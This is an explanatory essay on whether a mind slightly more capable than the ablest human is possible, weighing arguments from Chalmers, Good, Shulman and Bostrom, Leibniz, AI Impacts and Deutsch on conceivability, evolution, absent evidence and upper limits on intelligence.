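# Arguments that a mind slightly above human level is possible

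## What does the argument claim?

The argument claims that a mind slightly above human level could exist, even if nobody has ever observed one. "Human level" here means the performance of the ablest humans, and a "mind" is anything that does intellectual work, whatever it is made of. Human brains show that a mind of human ability can exist, and nothing marks the ablest human as the limit. This claim is more modest than those in most of the debate about minds beyond human level, which concerns a gap roughly like the one between people and mice.

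Early writers tended to take the conclusion for granted. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about artificial intelligence (AI), quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". That presupposes some room above those powers. The argument tries to say why anyone should believe in the room:

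1. A mind of human level is possible, because human brains exist. An actual example of a thing, or existence proof, settles that the thing can exist.
2. Minds have an order, so that it means something to call one abler than another. The trouble is that one mind may be better at algebra and worse at diplomacy, and then it is unclear whether anyone can rank the two.
3. Nothing makes the human level the maximum. This step fails if the ablest humans already stand at or near an upper limit.
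4. So a mind one step above the human level is possible. To say how much "one step" is, and whether many such steps add up to a large one, somebody has to supply a unit of intelligence.

Step 3 can be read in two ways. It could mean that the human level is not the maximum, in which case the conclusion follows, but the premise already asserts nearly all of it. It could also mean that nobody has found a reason for a maximum at that level. This is much easier to accept, but the conclusion no longer follows strictly and becomes a bet that the limit does not lie exactly at the human level. Imagining a greater mind would prove the conclusion only if being able to conceive of something showed that it could exist.

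The argument also claims only that such a mind is physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature allow it. A mind is feasible if people could also create it, and someone who accepts all four steps can still doubt that people could build a mind more capable than their own. If a machine has already passed the human level, the argument is no longer needed, because the machine's existence proves that such a mind is possible.

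### Chalmers's three premises

The best-known formal setting for the argument is *The Singularity* (2010), in which the philosopher of mind David Chalmers examines the idea that machines will design more intelligent machines, which will design still more intelligent ones, until human intelligence is far behind. He uses "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He provisionally assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, and he does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence.

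His argument then has three premises, each with the rider "absent defeaters".

| Premise | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI before long | People could emulate a brain; evolution has already produced human-level intelligence |
| Extension | If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after | Builders will reach AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems |
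| Amplification | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after | The proportionality thesis: more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems |

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could each be a defeater. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because, if it covered everything that might prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Under the narrow definition, if no mind above the human level can exist, the extension premise is false, but this impossibility is not a defeater.

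Of the three premises, the four-step argument bears only on the extension premise, and it covers only part of that one. Chalmers's "AI" starts at the level of an average human, so the premise covers the range from an ordinary person to somewhere above the most able one. Most of that range needs no argument, because existing people already occupy it. The dispute is about the part above the most able person. The premise is also a forecast, whereas the four steps are meant to show only that a mind above that level is possible.

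The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method of making intelligent systems can be improved without limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers answered that AI+ does not require unlimited improvement: "small finite extendibility is enough". He was less sure about AI++, and conceded that he had no knockdown argument that it is possible.

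Critics of the singularity hypothesis often don't dispute that a mind slightly above human level is possible. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that artificial systems may meaningfully approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, though he allows that this may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A reader could accept everything in his paper and still believe that a mind slightly more capable than any human is possible.

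### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the amplification premise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

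Good defines his machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. The argument for a slightly abler mind concerns AI+, which need only be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, by any amount. Good starts by assuming his machine, so a person could find no fault in his reasoning and still ask for a reason to believe that such a machine can exist.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form. He inferred that the main difficulty may lie in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times as much, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would reach "the level of the baby Newton and better".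 The step from human level to AI+ rests on the words "and better", which Good does not argue for separately. He assumes that the cost curve continues past Newton. He did consider whether machine intelligence has a ceiling and judged it "odds on" that it does not, though he remarked in a note that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise.

### Why expect human-level AI at all?

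The four steps take human-level minds from biology. Chalmers needs artificial ones, and he has two arguments for them.

In the first argument, the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximate its patterns of behaviour. An emulation that behaves like a human counts as AI.

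The main objection is that minds do something no computer can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers thinks all three are wrong, but he also replies that his argument doesn't require an AI to be a computer. If the brain relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm, as Penrose believes, builders could put those processes into an artificial system. John Searle and Ned Block raised a different worry, that an emulation might behave like a person but have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by using "intelligence" to mean behaviour and dispositions to behave, since a system whose outputs look superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life.

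The remaining view is that something nonphysical steers the brain and that no one can copy it. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for a dualism this strong. He still considers the question open.

Several commentators raised practical objections to emulation. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of the journal symposium on the paper, reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield called the brain non-computational and that Francis Heylighen thought it inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers replied that an emulation can include a body and an environment, though this takes more computing power. He allowed a century to simulate cells and their connections, another for whatever internal structure that leaves out, and a third for body and environment, and he admitted that these rough figures were "seat-of-the-pants estimates".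 The case that emulation is physically possible is much stronger than any case about when people could do it.

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. He mentioned that a critic might attribute evolution's success to an enormous amount of luck, and this turned out to be the serious objection.

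*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two hypotheses. On the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce such brains. On the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produces them. On either hypothesis, a civilisation that looks back on its past will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, because the planets where evolution failed have no observers. The fact that humans evolved therefore cannot by itself show that evolving them was easy.

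How much this weakens the argument depends on what people may infer from their own existence, which is unsettled. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they had been drawn at random from all observers of some relevant kind. If the kind is "evolved intelligent beings", every member will observe that evolution produced intelligence, whether that was easy or hard, so the observation favours neither hypothesis. Under the rival self-indication assumption, one's existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This multiplies the odds of the easy hypothesis over the hard one by 10<sup>1000</sup>, enough to outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some will object to the assumption because it supports so strong a conclusion without any study of the fossil record.

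They also looked for evidence that the selection effect does not undermine. Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not necessarily in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later developed memory and tool use, and crows and elephants separately developed similar abilities. The evolution of fairly clever animals from ones with primitive nervous systems was therefore probably not a rare accident. The evidence is weaker for the origin of nervous systems, which these lineages inherited from the same ancestor, and for the final step to human-level intelligence, which only one of them took. On that final step, a statistical model of improbable evolutionary steps suggests that at most one occurred in the six million years since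 humans and chimpanzees diverged, which fits Good's guess that evolving the lizard was the hard part.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects do not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. They were much less hopeful about re-running evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup>. They could not say how much computation a clever shortcut would save. Chalmers accepted much of their analysis and gave evolution "a secondary role" behind emulation.

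The selection effect does not weaken step 1, the claim that human-level minds are possible, because even an event that happens on one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> is allowed by the laws of nature. It does bear on whether human-level AI is feasible, because if evolution needed extraordinary luck, we could not infer from its success that engineers can repeat what it did.

### Possible, likely, dangerous

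People who argue about minds above the human level often conflate the claims that such a mind is possible, that someone will build it, and that it would be dangerous. Good took a position on each. He thought ultraintelligent machines were possible and likely to be built soon. In 1962 he guessed that one would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he expected one by the end of the century. Both predictions failed, which counts against Good as a forecaster but has no bearing on whether such a machine could exist. On the question of danger, he wrote in 1965 that humanity's survival depends on building the machine early. He added a condition that many later quotations omit, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

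The claims also need different evidence. Obstacles such as wars and bans affect whether anyone builds such a mind, not whether it could exist. Whether it would be dangerous depends heavily on its aims and on what people let it do, and neither can be inferred from a ranking of minds by ability.

The claim that such a mind is possible is the weakest of these claims, but it matters in debates about catastrophic risk because the case for worry usually begins with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and the first key point of its case is that intelligence has no ceiling at the human level. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reproduces a similar opening by the researcher Daniel Dewey, who says that physics and computational complexity limit intelligence, but that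 human brains, and even whole societies of them, are probably far from those limits. A reader who believes that no machine can outthink the ablest person has little reason to plan for controlling one that does, and tends to drop the subject before any discussion of probability.

Even if there is a limit on how intelligent a mind can be, speed and numbers would be enough to put a mind far ahead of any human opponent. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. That being need not have any thought those scientists couldn't have had.

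## Does conceiving of a greater mind show that one could exist?

It is easy to imagine a mind slightly more capable than any human's. For example, we can imagine the best mathematician who ever lived finding each proof a little sooner and making fewer mistakes. Nothing about this sounds absurd, which is much of the argument's appeal. Philosophers disagree about how strongly the ease of imagining such a mind supports the claim that one could exist.

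### From conceivable to feasible

A thing is conceivable if someone can imagine or describe it without contradiction. That doesn't make it physically possible, and even physically possible things may not be feasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007), a survey of how anyone can know what is possible, shows the kinds of possibility as nested ovals. Logical possibility is the widest. Inside it is metaphysical possibility, which on the usual view covers every way the world could have been, even under other laws of nature. Physical possibility is narrower, and practical possibility, which roughly matches "feasible", is narrower still. For example, a spaceship that travels faster than light involves no contradiction, but the laws of nature rule it out. Those laws allow a flight from Rome to New York in under three hours, but no airline can provide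 one.

Most of the philosophical work concerns the outer ovals. Stephen Yablo holds that to conceive of something is to imagine a world that one takes to contain it, and that doing so gives some evidence that the thing is possible. He compares this with eyesight, which gives good grounds for belief even though people sometimes see wrongly. Chalmers, in work separate from his singularity paper, makes the stronger claim that the right kind of conceiving guarantees possibility. Failing to spot a contradiction isn't enough, since someone who knows no chemistry sees nothing wrong with water that contains no hydrogen. A person must form a positive picture of the situation, and the picture must survive any amount of further reasoning by a thinker with no cognitive limits.

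Peter van Inwagen is more sceptical. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, quote his example of transparent iron. You can imagine a Nobel Prize winner thanking her supporters and holding up a clear lump of it to a cheering crowd. Van Inwagen objects that you have then imagined a speech and something that looks like glass. In his view, to imagine transparent iron you would need the level of detail that physicists use to explain superconductivity. The same objection applies to the slightly abler mathematician. We imagined her finishing proofs sooner, but we imagined nothing about the brain that produces them. We could imagine her in just the same way even if the wiring of brains, or the heat they give off, made such a person impossible.

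Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri think van Inwagen's argument fails because it requires people to imagine whole possible worlds in sufficient detail, and they find it far from obvious that there are any possible worlds. However, they defend a weaker thesis that still supports his warning about philosophical method. *Modal epistemology made concrete* offers another response, that people may assume the missing details could be filled in when analogies with familiar cases support this, so most of the evidence comes from the familiar cases.

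We can leave much of this dispute unsettled, because even if Chalmers is right, conceiving of a greater mind shows only that it is possible under some laws of nature, and the argument needs a mind that the actual laws allow. The philosopher G. W. Leibniz described two better ways to show that a thing is possible in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684, translated 2004). We can know from experience that it exists, or we can analyse the notion of it into parts that we know to be possible and compatible with one another, as we do when we understand how to produce the thing. Human brains show in the first way that human-level minds are possible. We have no such example of a mind above that level, unless a recent machine is one, and nobody can yet give the complete analysis that the second way requires.

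Resemblance to real things gives weaker support, though people rely on it every day. Sonia Roca-Royes, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, has an unbroken wooden table called Messy. She knows that Messy can break because she once owned a twin of it that did. Brains also resemble one another, and they vary in ability. But the twin table really broke, whereas no human brain has ever surpassed all human brains. We can get closer to a real example by combining different people's abilities. One person has had an extraordinary memory and another an extraordinary gift for algebra, so both abilities are real and only the combination is new. This still leaves Leibniz's question of whether the parts are compatible.

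### Leibniz's wheel

Leibniz criticised a proof, revived by Descartes, that God must exist because existence belongs to the idea of a most perfect being. He argued that the proof shows only that if God is possible, then God exists, and that we can understand a phrase without noticing that it hides a contradiction. His favourite example was "the fastest motion". Suppose that a wheel turns with the fastest possible motion and that one spoke extends beyond the rim. The end of that spoke completes each turn in the same time as a nail on the rim but travels round a larger circle, so it moves faster than the nail. This contradicts the assumption that nothing could move faster, so Leibniz concluded that a fastest motion is impossible.

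People often defend the possibility of a greater mind in the same way, by taking any proposed maximum and imagining a little more. Leibniz's conclusion turned out to be false. There is a maximum speed, about 300,000 kilometres per second, which is the speed of light in a vacuum.

The mistake is to assume that one can lengthen the spoke and leave everything else unchanged. The speed of a point on a wheel is its distance from the hub multiplied by the rate of turning. If the rim moves at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the tip of a spoke one fifth longer would have to move at 108 per cent, which no material object can do. A wheel with the longer spoke would therefore have to turn more slowly. The wheel would also lose the shape that Leibniz pictured. Plus Magazine's *Spinning wheel Ehrenfest paradox* explains that moving objects contract along their direction of motion, so the rim of a very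 fast wheel gets shorter. The spokes do not, because they lie across the motion. A perfectly rigid wheel that can turn at any rate is easy to picture but physically impossible.

Leibniz could not have discovered any of this by picturing his wheel more carefully.

He was right, however, that there is no fastest wheel. No material object reaches the speed of light, so for any moving rim there could be another that moves slightly faster. Yet every wheel stays below that same limit. Another step up can therefore always be possible even if the steps can't take you as far as you like.

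The wheel also doesn't show that the next step usually fails. Someone in 1684 could imagine an object moving slightly faster than light as easily as one moving slightly faster than a cannonball, but only the second is possible. People had to study cannonballs and light to learn that cannonballs move far below the maximum speed and light moves at it. Similarly, evidence about how close human minds are to any limit has to come from what is known about brains and computation.

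### One step and many

Suppose for now that minds can be ranked by ability, and consider every level that the laws of nature allow. The human level is one of them. The claim that a higher level is also possible is false only if the human level is the maximum. The existence of a maximum does not by itself contradict the argument, because the conclusion is still true if that maximum is above the ablest human, whether slightly or enormously.

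The argument that a slightly greater mind is possible depends on the small assumption that there is no gap in the achievable levels just above the human one. If there were a gap, a far greater mind might be possible even if a slightly greater one was not. Such a gap would be strange, since ability seems to depend on many things that can change a little at a time, such as memory size or error rate.

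People are tempted to extend the argument from a mind one step above the human level to a mind two steps above, and eventually to one a million steps above. This reasoning has the same form as an ancient puzzle about heaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* lays out line by line. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two grains don't; if two don't, three don't. Every line looks acceptable, but the series ends in the false conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap.

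The argument about heaps is usually thought to fail because the word "heap" is vague, since nobody can name the grain that turns a pile into a heap. The argument about minds may fail for a simpler reason. The laws of nature could set an exact limit on the level a mind can reach, just as they set an exact speed that no material object can reach. One of the steps "if this level is possible, so is the next" would then be false, and we wouldn't know which.

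Suppose you are 99.9 per cent sure, at each level, that the next level is possible if this one is. You should then be 99.9 per cent sure of the first step and about 99 per cent sure of the first ten. Your confidence should drop to about 37 per cent for a thousand steps, and to less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. The 99.9 per cent figure is invented, and someone with a good theory of minds might justify a much higher one. Without such a theory, a person can be almost certain that the first step is possible and still doubt that thousands are. Anyone arguing for superintelligence needs further evidence, such as support for Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

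### What does it prove that nobody has seen one?

Another objection appeals to experience rather than imagination. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013) about a debate over superintelligence, observed that clever adults typically don't get cleverer with time, even if they devote their lives to studying intelligence. He added that self-reinforcing processes level off in the real world. His fallback was "I'll believe it when I see it." Caplan was attacking the idea of runaway self-improvement, but the demand to see something before believing it would count against a mind only slightly above human level too.

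In 2010 a sceptic raised a similar point on an internet forum, in a long discussion of the claims of the organisation now called MIRI. He complained that its supporters had built a consistent framework of inferences on very little data, and asked whether known physics supports the possibility of smarter-than-human intelligence. Another participant replied that it does, and that the possibility should be trivial to anyone with a sane reductionist view, on which minds are built from ordinary physical parts. This participant thought the sceptic lacked only an observation of such an intelligence, and was not entitled to that evidence.

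There is a sound principle behind that, even though it sounds like an evasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's appendices to *You're Entitled to Arguments, But Not (That Particular) Proof* illustrate it with a critic of evolution who demands a film of apes evolving into humans. If we had a camera that could record the distant past, the lack of such a film would count heavily against evolution. We have no such camera, so there would be no film whether or not evolution happened, and its absence is no evidence either way. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a similar complaint about people who wanted to see a fully general artificial intelligence before they would take work on its safety seriously. In 2010 nobody knew how to build a mind more capable than a human's, so laboratories would have contained none even if such minds were possible.

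The reply is weaker when it comes to nature. Nervous systems have been evolving for more than half a billion years, and if more capable minds are possible, evolution might have produced one. We know of none, which is some evidence that they aren't possible.

Stephens's *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011) sets out when a failed search counts as evidence that a thing doesn't exist. You must not already be certain that it exists, and you must take account of everything else you know. Most importantly, the signs you looked for must be more likely if the thing exists than if it doesn't. If you find no bear tracks in the snow around your cabin, you have evidence that no bear has visited. You have no such evidence if you never looked, or if your guest likes to cover up bear tracks. Stephens adds that these conditions don't settle how far your confidence should fall, because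 that requires numbers.

Suppose that you start out 80 per cent confident that minds above human level are possible. Suppose also that, if they are, there was a 10 per cent chance that evolution would already have produced one that we would know about. The chance of seeing none is then 90 per cent if such minds are possible and 100 per cent if they are not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

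(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.72 / 0.92 ≈ 0.78

Your confidence falls from 80 per cent to 78. If the 10 per cent were 90 instead, the same calculation would give 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29, and you should think such minds are probably impossible. The table also includes some values in between and a second person who starts out undecided.

| Chance that evolution would already have produced one, if possible | Confidence after seeing none, starting from 80% | Starting from 50% |
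|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 47% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 29% | 9% |

So the objection from experience works only if the figure in the first column is high. A reader of Yudkowsky's appendices argued for something like that in the case of molecular machines. He said that living cells have been evolving for over a billion years, so anything better would probably have evolved by now if it were possible. Another reader replied with a list of counterexamples that included steel, transistors, radio and lasers. Evolution plainly misses a good deal of what is possible. It also selects for leaving offspring, and intelligence is only one means to that, which makes a figure of 90 per cent hard to defend.

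Another reason to choose a low figure is that the most capable species on a planet will never meet a more capable one there. If evolution had gone further on Earth, the more capable creatures would probably be the ones discussing this question, and they would be asking about minds above their own. We were therefore likely to see no greater mind around us, wherever the limit lies.

The history of life also counts against concluding that a greater mind is impossible just because nobody has seen one. At every earlier stage, an observer who drew that conclusion would have been wrong, because a more intelligent creature later evolved. The present might be the exception, since past increases in intelligence do not guarantee another.

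Missing evidence can be useful even if it barely changes a probability. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Matthew Brewer points out that scientists who study the distant past rely on missing evidence even where they hardly expected to find anything. He thinks this is justified because the absence gives them a way to investigate related hypotheses. For minds, the obvious question to investigate is what kept brains from becoming more capable, and whether the same obstacle would hold back a machine.

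### How far does the existence proof reach?

Human brains are the argument's only solid evidence, and they prove slightly less than they seem to. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), an analysis by the AI research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, gives two cautions.

No person is the best at everything, so a single brain does not prove that one system can match the best human performance at every task. Perhaps a brain has room only for the knowledge that one career requires. A machine that could do any career would then have to store much more than a brain does, and might cost more to build. AI Impacts avoids this problem by counting all of humanity as one system. Together, people can do any task as well as the person who is best at it, and each extra task adds only the cost of that person's labour.

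Existing brains show that, for each task, some mind can match the best human at it. That is enough for AI Impacts, which defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that may share the work. But it doesn't show that a single mind can match the best human at every task. Such a mind would already be more capable than any person who has lived, so the argument can't start by assuming that one is possible.

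A mind could also be possible without being feasible to build. A waterfall in which the water moves exactly as it did at Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes is possible, because it has just happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose. AI Impacts gives a second example. A hash function turns any input into a short, scrambled output. Computing the output takes an instant, but with a good hash function, finding an input that produces a given output can be hopeless, even when you know that one exists. Parents create human-level minds all the time, but AI Impacts notes that this doesn't straightforwardly show that people can create a quite different system that is just as intelligent.

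AI Impacts nevertheless thinks that minds are unlike the waterfall. It identifies two natural reasons why something possible might be intractable to produce. The first is that the description may be too hard to turn into instructions. For example, "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" picks out an exact arrangement of water without specifying where to put each drop. The second is that the instructions may be too delicate to carry out, because a tiny error at the start grows until the water is somewhere else. AI Impacts argues that neither difficulty appears to apply to superhuman intelligence, so its possibility strongly suggests that it is feasible. As further support, it points out that existing AI systems already do many human-like tasks, such as recognising images and writing.

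AI Impacts says little about why the two difficulties are absent. One possible reason is that the Niagara example requires one exact arrangement of water, while a greater mind only has to perform well. Many different arrangements might do that, just as any river that runs over a cliff makes a waterfall. Brains also tolerate a lot of noise and damage, so a mind need not depend on perfect control of every particle.

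The hash function is a more worrying comparison, because the difficulty is finding the right input, and nobody can tell when a guess is close. People who design AI systems have an easier search, since a slightly better system usually scores slightly better on tests. They can build on each improvement instead of searching blindly, at least while they can still recognise improvements.

A small difference in ability can still be hard for a designer to produce. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, examined the argument that AI must pass quickly from the level of the least able humans to that of the most able, because their brains are nearly identical. She compared people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which do hundreds of miles per hour while others barely crawl. If a car crawls because its fuel tank is broken, an afternoon's work may fix it, since nearly all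 the design work is already done. Someone whose home-made car has just reached two miles per hour may be two centuries away from matching the fast ones. The smartest humans could likewise be the people in whom a shared design has suffered the least damage, for example from harmful mutations. If so, an engineer could not infer from the small differences between human brains that the next improvement is easy. Once there was no damage left to repair, further improvement would require a better design.

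## Are the ablest humans near the upper limit?

Evolution didn't select for the greatest possible intelligence, so it would be a strange coincidence if human ability had stopped exactly at the upper limit. This is the main argument that a slightly abler mind is possible. Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may set a bound, but he would find it surprising if evolution had recently reached it or come close. Eliezer Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can disprove a limit just above human intelligence without a specific theory of how minds work. He still thinks such a limit would be arbitrary, since evolution got from chimpanzee-like apes to humans with a brain only about three times as large, and evolution doesn't produce optimal systems.

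We can put rough numbers on the accident. Suppose that ability has a scale on which the ablest humans score 1, and that the limit lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000. Suppose also that each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the limit. The chance that the limit lies within 1 per cent of the human level is then

ln(1.01) / ln(1,000) ≈ 0.0014,

or about 0.14 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for narrower ranges and looser ideas of "near".

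| Highest value the limit could have | Chance it is within 1% of the human level | Within 10% | Within double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times human level | 1.4% | 14% | 100% |
| 10 times | 0.4% | 4% | 30% |
| 1,000 times | 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% |

Nobody knows what range to use, and the scale is just as arbitrary. Suppose we measure ability by a test with 100 marks, on which the ablest person scores 99. The limit then lies between 99 and 100, and if every value in between is equally likely, there is a 99 per cent chance that it is within 1 per cent of the human level. Yet a mind that scored 99.99 would make a hundredth as many mistakes as the ablest person, which many people would call an enormous improvement.

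So the argument doesn't show how much room there is above the ablest humans, but it gives better support for there being some. If we spread our probability for the limit smoothly over a range of values, the chance that it falls exactly at their level is zero, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that.

The coincidence argument assumes that probability is spread smoothly over the possible limits. Suppose someone has a reason to think that the human level is a natural stopping point, and gives that idea a 20 per cent chance. The chance that the limit is within 1 per cent of us then rises from 0.14 per cent to about 20.1 per cent. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case for giving our own level no special weight.

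### What a ceiling would look like

Evolution can reach a limit without aiming at it, and this is no more a coincidence than water reaching the rim of a bucket left under a running tap. For example, the rod cells that humans use to see in dim light can respond to a single photon, the smallest amount of light there is. Someone who used the coincidence argument to predict that evolution could make rod cells more sensitive to faint light would have been wrong, because a cell can't detect less than one photon.

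However, when there is a limit of this kind, many competitors end up tied at it. Toads, for example, also have rod cells that respond to single photons. The same is true of a mental skill, playing noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which AI Impacts mentions as a game that people can play perfectly. Any two adults who pay attention will draw every time, and no machine can do better.

AI Impacts adds some everyday tasks on which people already get most of the value available, such as choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking or writing down a phone number. A machine could do these faster or more cheaply, but it could hardly do them much better. On many other tasks, including the board game Go, people don't appear to be so close to the limit. AI Impacts admits it has not seen a careful accounting of how much room for improvement there is across tasks, so its claim rests on examples.

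The examples support the modest conclusion that the ablest humans are probably below the upper limit. A mind that always drew with people at noughts and crosses would still be abler than they are if it beat them at other things. In hard intellectual work, mathematicians differ a great deal in what they can prove, and the best of them regularly fail at problems that turn out to have solutions. If people had reached a ceiling, we would expect many of them to perform equally well. Nor has any other species reached our level and stopped there. It is still possible that one extraordinary person has reached the limit alone, but that would require the same coincidence as before.

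MIRI's *The Problem* says without qualification that "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." One reason it gives is that people are very far from optimal at some basic skills that science needs, such as mental arithmetic, which evolution never shaped brains to do. Another is that when people have found a way to automate a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than people. But the tasks that people automated first may be the ones brains are least suited to, which would bias this record. People were never close to the limit in mental arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to the tasks where they might be.

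In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI will stop improving around the human level, but they are more confident of this for groups of AI systems working together than for a single system. The distinction matters because a large group can outperform any person even if none of its members does.

The same report describes a mathematical upper limit on intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of its contributors, had earlier proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average performance over every task that a computer could present, with simpler tasks counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. The maximum on this measure is therefore above the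 level of humans and of any machine that people could build. But for the simplest such programs, the computing power needed for each equal gain in score grows very rapidly, so the theory leaves open how far above people a real machine could get.

### Are humans already universal thinkers?

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, gives a principled reason for treating the human level as special. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is a form of computation. A computer is universal if its basic operations, combined in the right order, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. For example, a laptop can run the same programs as a supercomputer, given enough time and storage. Deutsch concludes that human brains can think anything that an artificial mind can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that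 technology can equalise both.

If he is right, universality is a threshold, and it is no accident that humans are at the level they are. Every species or machine that crosses the threshold reaches that same level and can surpass us only in speed and memory.

In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch to defend this. Deutsch responded to a suggestion by the astronomer Martin Rees that apes can't understand quantum mechanics, so perhaps extraterrestrials have concepts that we could never understand. Even extra hardware wouldn't help us, on this view, because their brains have special parts for those concepts. Deutsch replied that a special part of a brain can only be another computer. If someone were born without the part that produces mathematical insight, he argued, an artificial device could work out which signals that part would have sent and which chemicals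 it would have adjusted, and the person would then have the insight.

Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that a problem this common must be in the software rather than the hardware. He said these people would have to learn a whole intellectual culture, much as his own relatives had to learn languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel then noted that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted by different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unmeasured trait that parents respond to without noticing. Patel thought it odd that parents could reliably detect something researchers had failed to find.

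If this were a debate about heredity, I would say Patel has the stronger argument, but the case for a slightly abler mind doesn't depend on who is right.

People differ in what they can do, whether because of their genes, upbringing or interests. A mind that could do slightly more than the most capable person would be above human level.

Universality means that a machine could run any program, not that its current program is a good one. Two identical laptops can run chess programs of very different strength. A person could in principle carry out any program by hand, but far too slowly to match a computer's performance. A modern processor performs about ten billion operations in a few seconds, which would take a person more than 300 years at one operation per second without sleep.

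Also, even if people can understand every explanation that any mind could produce, they would not necessarily discover all of them. Somebody has to give a universal computer its program, whereas a scientist has to come up with the explanation.

Deutsch himself believes that our ancestors could already think creatively hundreds of thousands of years ago, but that their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that a typical generation invented nothing. If so, universal thinkers can differ enormously in what they achieve.

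He also concedes what the argument needs when he says technology can remedy differences in speed and memory. If it can give people more of both, the improved people will be more capable than anyone alive today. Chalmers defines the human level by current human standards and counts people with brain implants as artificial, so a sufficiently improved person would be an example of AI+.

Deutsch may still be right that no idea is permanently closed to human beings. That would matter a great deal to anyone who fears minds as far above us as we are above insects. But a mind could be slightly abler than ours without having any ideas we can't reach. It could reach the same ideas with fewer mistakes or from less evidence. Whether a mind that only reached them sooner would count as abler depends on how we rank minds.

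### What held brains back

Several limits on the human brain have little to do with thinking. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and MIRI notes that the canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking upright. The brain also makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, a serious disadvantage for an animal that may not find food tomorrow. A machine doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, and its owners can pay for more electricity.

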